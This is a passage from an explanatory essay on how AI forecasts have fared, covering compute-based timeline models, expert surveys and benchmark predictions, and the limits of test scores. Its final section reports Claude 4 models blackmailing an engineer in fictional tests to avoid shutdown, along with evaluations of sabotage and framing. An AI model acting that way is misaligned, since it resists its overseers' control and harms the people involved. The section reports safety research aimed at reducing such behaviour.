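| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

Cotra's figures imply that by 2060 companies could afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing. They would also have had 40 years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky would therefore be mildly surprised if transformative AI still didn't exist.

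This is a good answer to Yudkowsky about late dates. If someone finds a cheaper way to build AGI, it will arrive sooner, so the possibility of new methods is no reason to expect it after 2060. But that possibility also weakens Karnofsky's claim that nobody should put the chance of AGI by 2036 above 50%. That limit also depends on Cotra's growth rates, which Karnofsky thought people could improve, though he didn't expect the overall picture to change radically.

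### How the inputs turned out

In February 2026 Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in the Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He relied on *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, John Crox's 2025 report card on a version of the model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Alexander finds that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computation. (Cotra's spending forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was somewhat high, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released that year, cost $400 million to train.) They didn't account for companies also training their models for longer. Their worst error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for the same result. They expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI's data showed it tripling each year.

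Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. Her chief source was a 2020 study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test that they work on directly. Alexander says later research suggested the opposite, because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for a simple task like AlexNet's, while many remained for the hardest tasks.

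The adjustment had a large effect. Halving every 16 months is an improvement of 68% a year. If Cotra had used that figure unchanged, effective compute would have grown about 3.1-fold a year and increased by twelve powers of ten in 24 years instead of 30.

Alexander's growth figures need checking, because he uses 3.6 for two different quantities. One is the yearly growth that Cotra and Davidson expected in effective compute. The other is the growth that Epoch AI measured in computation alone, before any gains in efficiency. Crox gives different figures for effective compute:

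| Source | Growth forecast | Growth measured | Years to cross twelve powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's review | 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year | 22 as forecast, 12 as measured |
| Crox's report card | 2.5 times a year | 12 times a year | 30 as forecast, 11 as measured |

The sources nearly agree about what happened. Crox's figure of 2.5 for the forecast looks right, at least for the years after 2025, because Cotra's inputs multiply to the same number. She expected spending to rise faster before then, so an average that includes those years would be higher.

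By Crox's figures, Davidson expected the computation used in the largest training runs to grow by a factor of about 1.9 a year, but it grew by a factor of 4 to 5. That gap accounts for nearly half of his total error, measured in powers of ten. His estimate of algorithmic progress was still the largest single mistake.

Alexander also writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. Crox actually made two changes, and the measured growth rates alone don't move the date that far:

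| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Measured growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower computation requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

To get the lower requirement, Crox estimated that AI systems from late 2024 could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. Starting from 2.5%, Crox calculated that full automation needs about $2 \times 10^{32}$ operations, compared with $10^{36}$ in Davidson's original setting. Crox is right to call this change the more debatable one, because nobody had measured the 2.5% and the millionfold increase was also a judgment.

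Crox's overall figure of about 2030 is the average of three scenarios that assume different growth rates and requirements. The central scenario gives 2027 or 2028, the conservative one 2035 and the aggressive one 2026. The aggressive scenario had almost failed by December 2026, when METR still thought that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

Algorithmic progress is also harder to measure than spending. Some improvements help only one family of models, while others, such as the transformer, help large models more than small ones. In Crox's conservative scenario, efficiency improves by a factor of 1.5 a year, and Crox says the new reasoning models might have raised that factor to 10. If computation grows fourfold a year, a combined increase of twelve powers of ten takes 15 years at the lower rate and under 8 at the higher one.

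### When AI speeds up AI research

Davidson added feedback loops to Cotra's model. As the Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains, impressive demonstrations attract investors, whose money pays for larger training runs. AI can also do some of the research that improves the next generation of AI.

Whether this second kind of feedback accelerates without limit depends mainly on how quickly research gets harder. The parameter $r$ is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Crox keeps Davidson's value of 1.25 for $r$. If effort grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, efficiency grows by a factor of $2.4^{1.25}$, or about 3, which matches Epoch AI's figure.

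Now suppose AI does all the research, and doubling its efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. If $r$ is 1.25, the first doubling of efficiency leads to 1.25 more, those lead to about 1.56 more, and so on without limit. If $r$ is 0.8, the first doubling leads to 0.8 more, then 0.64, and the total never exceeds five. A fairly small difference in $r$ therefore determines whether progress explodes or fizzles out. Real feedback would be weaker, because researchers also need computers for experiments, and better software doesn't provide more computers.

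The feedback also does little until AI can do most of the work. If AI did half the tasks in a research project instantly and the other half took as long as before, the project would go only twice as fast. If it did 90% of them instantly, the project would go ten times as fast. So a company could use AI for most of its programming without speeding up its research much, if programming wasn't the bottleneck.

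This is why feedback affects Crox's date for full automation much less than it affects what comes after. In the central scenario, feedback brings that date forward by only one or two years. But effective compute grows by about ten powers of ten in the two years around full automation, twice as many as in the six years from 2022 to 2028. So a forecast could be quite accurate about when AGI arrives and still be completely wrong about the following year.

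People who build these models don't know how strong the feedback already is. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* noted that many AI researchers believed AI was speeding up their work, but that the size of the effect was unclear. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, wanted to extrapolate from regular experiments on how much AI speeds up programmers, but he didn't have the data. Alexander thought in February 2026 that the effect had barely begun.

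### The AI 2027 timeline model

The AI Futures Project's earlier model, published in April 2025 with the *AI 2027* scenario, measured the distance to advanced AI in time horizons instead of comparing AI with brains. Its milestone was a "superhuman coder", an AI as productive as a leading AI company would be if it had 30 times as many programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast.

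One of the model's two methods started with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. In the version with accelerating growth, the first doubling took four and a half months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters had to judge what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose ten years, and another forecaster chose six weeks.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model and its code. Its main target was the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ and each one takes 10% less time than the last, the time needed for $n$ doublings is

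$$T_0\,\frac{1 - 0.9^{\,n}}{0.1}.$$

However large $n$ is, this never exceeds $10\,T_0$. With a first doubling of four and a half months, the horizon reaches infinity after 45 months, wherever it started. The starting point should matter a great deal in a forecast, but here it hardly does:

| Starting horizon | Doublings to reach ten working years | Time with accelerating growth | Time with a constant 4.5-month doubling |
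|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 37 months | 6 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 45 months | 20 years |

Starting the model from a horizon 60 billion times shorter would delay the arrival of superhuman coders by only eight months. The model's other adjustments change the exact dates, but in a test with the 15-nanosecond start, superhuman coders still arrived around 2026 in many simulations. titotal also complained that the forecasters had treated the 10% as certain, although it was one of the most important numbers in the model.

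The forecasters expected the curve to accelerate because, if AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite, which never happens with an ordinary exponential. This is a fair argument that growth will speed up at some point. But it doesn't establish when, so it can't justify the 10%, and titotal was right to object.

Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. The December 2025 version moved the median for a superhuman coder from 2027 or 2028 to about 2032. The AI Futures Project explains a five-year shift from the earlier model's accelerating version as follows:

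| Reason for the change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before the milestone | About 2 years later |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly about time horizons | About 1 year later |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computation and staff | About 1 year later |
| Counting computation for experiments as well as researchers' work | About 1 year later |

The old model left out diminishing returns. It assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, efficiency would keep improving twice as fast forever, even as good ideas got harder to find. A bug in the code also overstated how much early AI systems would speed up research. The project says that fixing these problems and making other improvements to the model changed its forecast more than new evidence about AI did.

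The old model gave Lifland a date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he expected unknown mistakes to make the model's date too early. He now thinks 2030 was the better forecast. His adjustment was intuitive, but he had written down both numbers, so anyone could see its size and compare it with the later revision.

The new model still depends heavily on the shape of the curve. When Kokotajlo replaced accelerating growth with an ordinary exponential, his date for an automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. Using the recent doubling time of about four months moved it earlier, to 2030. METR's November 2026 results, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, support the faster growth rate. The model in the project's 2026 update gives an automated coder a 70% chance of existing by January 2030, so the update doesn't continue the move towards later dates.

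### Whether one wrong input ruins the forecast

Cotra's central date was probably too late because she underestimated growth. The first AI 2027 model probably gave dates that were too early because the AI Futures Project overestimated how much AI would speed up research before the milestone. Explicit models don't protect forecasters from large errors, and multiplying many inputs can make a guess look more precise than it is.

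Explicit parameters do make errors easier to find. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image recognition, years before Crox showed how much this mattered. Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research correctly guessed that algorithmic progress would be faster. He also objected that Cotra should have used ranges for growth rates instead of single values. Suppose someone in 2020 had thought growth of 2.5, 5 and 12 times a year equally likely. Crossing twelve powers of ten would then have taken 30, 17 or 11 years. They would have given a one-in-three chance to crossing within 12 years, which a fixed rate of 2.5 rules out.

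A wrong input distorts a forecast less when the forecaster admits being unsure of it. Cotra treated the amount of computation as very uncertain, and errors there mattered little. Alexander says the high and low estimates roughly cancelled out, so keeping only the brain comparison with a horizon of hours to days would hardly have changed her forecast date. She was too sure of the growth rates, and errors in them mattered much more.

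Forecasters who relied on judgment predicted the same inputs no more accurately. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put superforecasters' 2022 predictions into Cotra's model and got a median date of about 2090 for transformative AI. The largest cause of the late date was the superforecasters' expectation that spending would double only every 8.4 years. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but a company had already spent more than that by 2023.

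When the institute asked them directly, superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, although the model gives about 35% with their own inputs. They may have had good reasons to reject the rest of the model. But nobody can check the 3.75% against data on spending or chip prices, because the superforecasters didn't calculate it from such inputs.

The record so far therefore supports using explicit models rather than unexplained dates, but only for finding out which inputs matter and correcting them. It doesn't yet show that the models can predict AGI. Alexander says that the corrected date of 2030 "matches the current vibes", but people who expect AGI around 2030 have watched the same growth in computation, so their agreement is weak evidence that the date is right. Epoch AI can measure how fast companies are adding computation, but nobody can measure how much AGI needs until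 someone builds it.

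## How forecasts about AI have turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI's arrival yet, but the predicted dates have passed for many other AI forecasts, which range from the next year's test scores to driverless taxis. Some greatly underestimated progress, while others predicted advances decades too early.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from literature published since 1950. Of 257 predictions about AI, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human ability. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or, if the prediction gave probabilities, the year with a 50% chance. He did not adjust the dates for predictions of AI somewhat below or above human level, because the two kinds were about equally common.

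Experts' predictions of when AI would arrive often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive. They also rejected the theory that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying, because only 12 of the 55 people whose lifespan they could estimate gave a date within five years of their expected death.

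Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had misread a column recording how each person reached the prediction, in which "expert authority" was one of eight possible answers. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others were in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Katja Grace of AI Impacts could find the error because the data were public.

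Armstrong then sorted the predictions by what people did for a living:

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they seem to differ. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose 10 to 25 years. People who think AGI is close have more reason to work on it, so this difference doesn't show that the AGI researchers knew more.

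The failed predictions are also weaker evidence than they look. Human-level AI didn't exist in 2012, so at that point every prediction in the collection was either wrong or still untested. People may also be more likely to publish a prediction if its date is exciting. Donald Michie's 1970s survey, which the collection counts as one prediction, covered about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions before 1980. Most respondents expected human-level AI to arrive after 2014.

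AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* concludes that many individual predictions of when AI will arrive must be inaccurate, since some differ by a century, but that the whole set could still be informative. It also notes that old and new predictions put AI a similar number of years away, which is weak evidence that forecasters weren't learning much from events.

### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey reaches people who would never publish a date of their own. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the largest one in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023. These are the median dates from that survey and the one before it:

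| Milestone | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 |

The first date was 2061 in a 2016 survey. It moved one year earlier in the 2022 survey and another 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys.

The two rows are hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job. Adoption shouldn't account for the 69-year gap, because the survey told people to ignore it under both definitions and consider only what would be feasible. The gap therefore mainly shows how much the wording matters. Sarma and colleagues report that even for a single milestone, how a question is framed can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. That is as large as the shift from 2060 to 2047, so surveys are comparable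 only if their questions are framed the same way.

Wording also caused trouble for LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). One question asked panelists what share of the panel would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported these shares as probabilities, then corrected the report after commenters on its *Introducing LEAP* objected. The difference matters because someone who expects a quarter of the panel to call progress "rapid" may be almost certain that most of the panel won't.

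None of these long-range forecasts has reached its target date, but the revisions are still informative. A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now. One large revision may be a reasonable response to a surprise, but repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that people are reacting too slowly. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts of advanced AI on the website Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about five. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls a 2016 essay that took 8,500 words to justify a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036.

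Sarma and colleagues think the trend is more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and computation models all show it. But the people behind these methods saw the same chatbots and read each other's forecasts, so the methods aren't fully independent. The revisions also haven't all gone in the same direction, since the AI Futures Project moved its date several years later in December 2025. A commenter on Toner's post describes a room of computational physicists who laughed when someone asked whether AI might soon replace them.

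### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasts of test scores come due quickly, so their record is much better. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest on how well AI would do on four benchmarks over the next four years. The first results came in June 2022:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
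| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the AI | 70.4% | 66.6% |

When the contest began, the best model had scored 6.9% on the MATH benchmark. Forecasters expected 52% by June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high, but a Google model nearly reached that score three years early.

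The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked about MATH and MMLU too. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that participants had given to the results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
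| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, but this assumes the results were independent. Advances in language models contributed to all four. If a single surprise caused them all, its probability could have been as high as 2.3%, so the results in the table are closer to one large forecasting error than to four separate ones.

The forecasters weren't cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 600,000, but the machines removed 10,000.

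A group that expected more of AI made more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which 421 people, mostly followers of the website AI Digest, predicted the best scores at the end of 2025. Half of them thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
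|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts look slightly more impressive than they were. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath soon after the survey opened, so some people had seen part of the jump before they answered. Even so, the changes were large and the forecasts were mostly close. People who expected machines to surpass humans before 2030 predicted higher scores than the others but were no more accurate, so accuracy on these short-term forecasts didn't show whose timelines to trust.

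The same people did worse on questions about the wider world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They were also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. It raised three and removed the fourth. The median forecasts for those three were 60%, 65% and 30%. Their average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to prove much.

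LEAP's experts were too cautious again in late 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter points out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had already solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. The 33% score still came about five years earlier than the median expert expected, but AI had improved less than the scores suggest.

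The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in areas such as design, architecture and video. The projects had taken professionals about 29 hours on average. Reviewers judge whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's. The best agent at the time met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

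This jump looks like a surprise, but only forecasts from October 2025 could show how many people it surprised, and the index was new, so forecasters had no trend to extend. In Anthropic's comparison, two other leading models scored about 21%, so a forecast of 20% for "late 2026" could have looked accurate if it came due just before Fable's release and badly wrong if it came due just after.

### Forecasts of a mathematical breakthrough

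Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress that takes hard work and money, which people predict fairly well, from progress that takes new insight. Their examples of the second kind were famous open problems in mathematics, and they noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve one.

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The experts' median probabilities were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). A quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. In September 2026, OpenAI published its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s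 $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported.

Many of the panelists with low forecasts had relied on a base rate, since people had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution within five years is $1 - e^{-5/25}$, or 18%, close to the panel's median. One expert quoted the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that people were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems.

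Panelists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year or a year and a half. The solution came from a different company, about two months after that period ended. Hassabis had a commercial interest, but his remark was a better guide than the historical record, though few people could have known that in advance.

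Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run LEAP, gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says that Hassabis's statement influenced him most and that he also read the prize rules. He gave just 2% for 2027 because the Clay Institute recognises a solution only if it was published at least two years earlier and mathematicians generally accept it.

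Because of that rule, the 2027 question will resolve as "no", even though AI solved the problem in 2026. Mayland's 2% forecast will get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004, and the panel's 10% will get 0.01. Someone who thought AI would never do serious mathematics could get an equally good score. The 2030 question could also resolve as "no", because the institute took seven years to recognise the only earlier solution.

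Forecasters on Metaculus were cautious too. In November 2025, 61 of them put the date of the next solution to a Millennium problem, by people or machines, at September 2031, according to a page by the user isinlor (2020). In June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) still showed a median of December 2035 for a solution by an AI working independently. That question had only 17 forecasters and requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so part of the delay they expected was for review and publication.

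### Forecasts that came too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016 Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk expected Tesla to have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. At the end of 2024, driverless cars provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips.

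Zimmer and Musk were promoting their companies, but Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had no such reason to exaggerate in 2016. He said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology. Hinton has since said that he was thinking only of image analysis and got the timing wrong. (Why better software doesn't quickly replace a profession is a separate question.)

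These cases are famous because they were wrong. AI Impacts' 2016 survey is more useful because hundreds of researchers answered the same questions. They were too optimistic about laundry, which they expected a robot to fold as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022. No robot could by then. Their forecast for mathematics was about 25 years too pessimistic. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for university students, in about 2050, but in 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's problems, on which the best human score had been 90.

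### Whether the errors can be corrected

If forecasts miss in the same direction every time, forecasters can correct them by adding the average miss. If the misses point in all directions, there is nothing to add. The average squared error is the sum of these two parts:

$$\text{mean squared error} = (\text{average error})^2 + \text{variance of the errors}$$

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, say that AI capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. That fits most of the test results, so a correction seems worth trying. In the first year of Steinhardt's contest, forecasts were 11.6 percentage points too low on average. Suppose the people in the 2025 survey had known this and added 11.6 points to each of their four percentage forecasts:

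| Benchmark | Original error | Error after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.1 too high | 18.7 too high |
| Cybench | 20.0 too low | 8.4 too low |
| OSWorld | 12.6 too low | 1.0 too low |
| FrontierMath | 0.7 too low | 10.9 too high |
| Typical error (root mean square) | 12.3 | 11.6 |

The correction improves the forecasts on two benchmarks, worsens them on the other two and barely changes the typical error. One very large miss on MATH also dominated Steinhardt's average. The AI enthusiasts in the 2025 contest probably needed less correction than the professional forecasters in the 2021 contest.

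Superforecasters and LEAP's experts have a more consistent record of underestimating AI's test scores, so it would be reasonable to raise their next forecasts of those scores somewhat, though nobody knows by how much. The underestimates also date from a few years of unusually fast progress, and if progress slows, the corrected forecasts will be too high.

The correction shouldn't be applied to every forecast about AI, since it would have made the ones about laundry and driverless taxis worse. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are even harder to correct. The old ones whose dates have passed were too early, which could be a reason to expect AGI later than today's forecasters do. But more recent surveys keep moving towards earlier dates, which could be a reason to expect it sooner.

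### Extrapolation and judgment on the same questions

Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat either the trend or a rule that predicted no change. The median of their forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat "no change" but not the trend. Many of the 38 questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and simple rules do well on those, so the overall result doesn't show which method was better for AI. On the MATH benchmark, for example, predicting no change would have been very inaccurate.

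LEAP's time-horizon forecast for the end of 2026 allows a direct comparison. Extending the starting horizon of 1.5 hours over the remaining 255 days, first with METR's original doubling time of 207 days and then with its figure of 131 days for models since 2023, gives

$$1.5 \times 2^{255/207} \approx 3.5 \text{ hours} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.5 \times 2^{255/131} \approx 5.8 \text{ hours}.$$

The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' forecast of 3.5 almost exactly match the older, slower trend. The 50% horizon reached about 40 hours in November. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of that, it is now around eight hours, and the recent trend's forecast would also have been too low, though closer than either group's. The Forecasting Research Institute had also asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours, and the median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster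 2028.

The 2025 survey provides similar evidence on Cybench, the benchmark where its forecasts were furthest off. Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen forecasters gave, and thinks the forecasts were low partly because people considered how hard the test seemed instead of extrapolating from its past scores. But extrapolation also failed in that survey. Many people predicted AI revenue by assuming it would double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the correct figure, $6.4 billion, would have given only $19.2 billion.

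No such comparison exists for most of the other forecasts. Steinhardt's forecasters had almost no past MATH scores to extrapolate from, and a Millennium problem has no score that rises from year to year because it is either solved or unsolved. The surveys' AGI dates can't be compared with anything until AGI arrives.

Forecasts of driverless cars' share of American ride-hailing trips in 2027 will soon test extrapolation in the physical world. The median expert in LEAP's survey predicted 7.3%. Mayland assumed that the share, 0.27% at the end of 2024, would double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. He expects regulation and slow expansion from city to city to hold driverless cars back, so this time the extrapolated forecast for 2027 is lower than the experts' median.

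## From measured capability to real-world outcomes

Forecasters have done best at predicting test scores, but governments and companies mostly want to know about jobs, medicine and safety. To predict these outcomes from test scores, a forecaster has to assume that the test measures the right ability, that the AI has the other abilities the work requires, that it will behave as its developers intended and that people will use it. A trend in scores supports none of these assumptions, so the lack of a theory of intelligence matters more for predicting outcomes than for predicting scores.

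### Better than people in 80% of fields

In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts and intelligence tests but couldn't match one-year-olds at seeing and moving around. AI is still uneven in this way, and what people find difficult is a poor guide to what machines will master last.

Suppose an AI does better than people in eight fields out of ten. If those eight make up most of the economically valuable cognitive work, it may already count as AGI. It doesn't under LEAP's stricter definition, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and its success in eight fields doesn't show how far it has to go in the other two. If it starts at half the human level in those two, it will catch up in one year if its performance doubles annually, but in 35 years if its performance rises by 2% a year.

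Even with a trend for the two weak fields, a forecaster would want to know why they lag. Perhaps nobody has collected enough training data for them, in which case spending more on data will probably solve the problem. Or perhaps both need an ability that current methods can't produce, such as learning on the job. A single idea might improve performance in both, but nobody could predict when someone would have it. A theory of intelligence would help forecasters tell which explanation is right.

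Most jobs also need several skills. If a job needs ten skills picked at random and an AI has 80% of all skills, the chance that the AI has all ten is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. Real jobs use related skills, so the share of jobs for which the AI has every skill could be much higher. Genewein and colleagues add that tasks that still need people would become economic bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate them. The last 20% of skills might therefore attract more effort than the first 80%, though that effort would help only if researchers knew what to try.

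### What a test score measures

Short tests work on people because someone who has one ability usually has related ones too. A driving examiner doesn't check whether a learner would recognise a fallen tree as an obstacle, because anyone who can handle a busy junction can do that. AI systems have different combinations of abilities, so an AI could pass the bar exam and still lack something every human lawyer has, such as a memory of what the client said last month.

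Scores can also rise when ability doesn't. If 30% of a test's questions have leaked into the training data, an AI that would otherwise score 50% will score $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 65\%$ if it has memorized the leaked answers. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of leaks in many widely used tests, and say that leading tests often become too easy within two years of release. They suggest adding new questions every month and keeping some questions secret.

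Keeping test questions secret doesn't help if the test leaves out part of the job. In 2025 METR gave an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 18 real programming tasks. Its code passed the automatic tests about 38% of the time, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to use, because of problems such as missing documentation and untidy formatting. Newer models are much better, but automatic tests still don't measure qualities like documentation and formatting.

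Companies also train their models to do well on the tests that customers look at. Someone who extends a trend in scores is therefore partly forecasting how hard companies will work on those tests. The forecast may come true even as the scores become a worse guide to performance outside the tests.

### How far trained behaviour carries over

Developers train AI systems to behave well and then test whether they do. More capable systems will have new powers and face situations that nobody has tested, so predicting their behavior requires knowing how far the training carries over to those powers and situations.

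A forecaster who had seen Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in 2025, only in conversation would have expected them to behave better than they did when they could act on their own. In fictional tests where a model could, for example, send emails, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that nearly all of the models' training in good behaviour consisted of ordinary conversations, which had been enough when people used AI mainly for chat.

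Kutasov and colleagues then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
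| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

About ten thousand examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation barely helped. The advice worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas with a twenty-eighth of the text, despite resembling the test much less. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automatic audit. The quality of the answers was crucial, as the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote them to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave).

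Good results on this test could also be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Claude Opus 4.5, trained with the newer methods, had a rate of 0%. But in situations very different from its training, Sonnet misbehaved far more often than Opus, despite their nearly identical scores on the dilemmas.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical final training in good behaviour can adopt different values, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. A forecaster who knows only about the final stage of training therefore can't tell which values a model will have.

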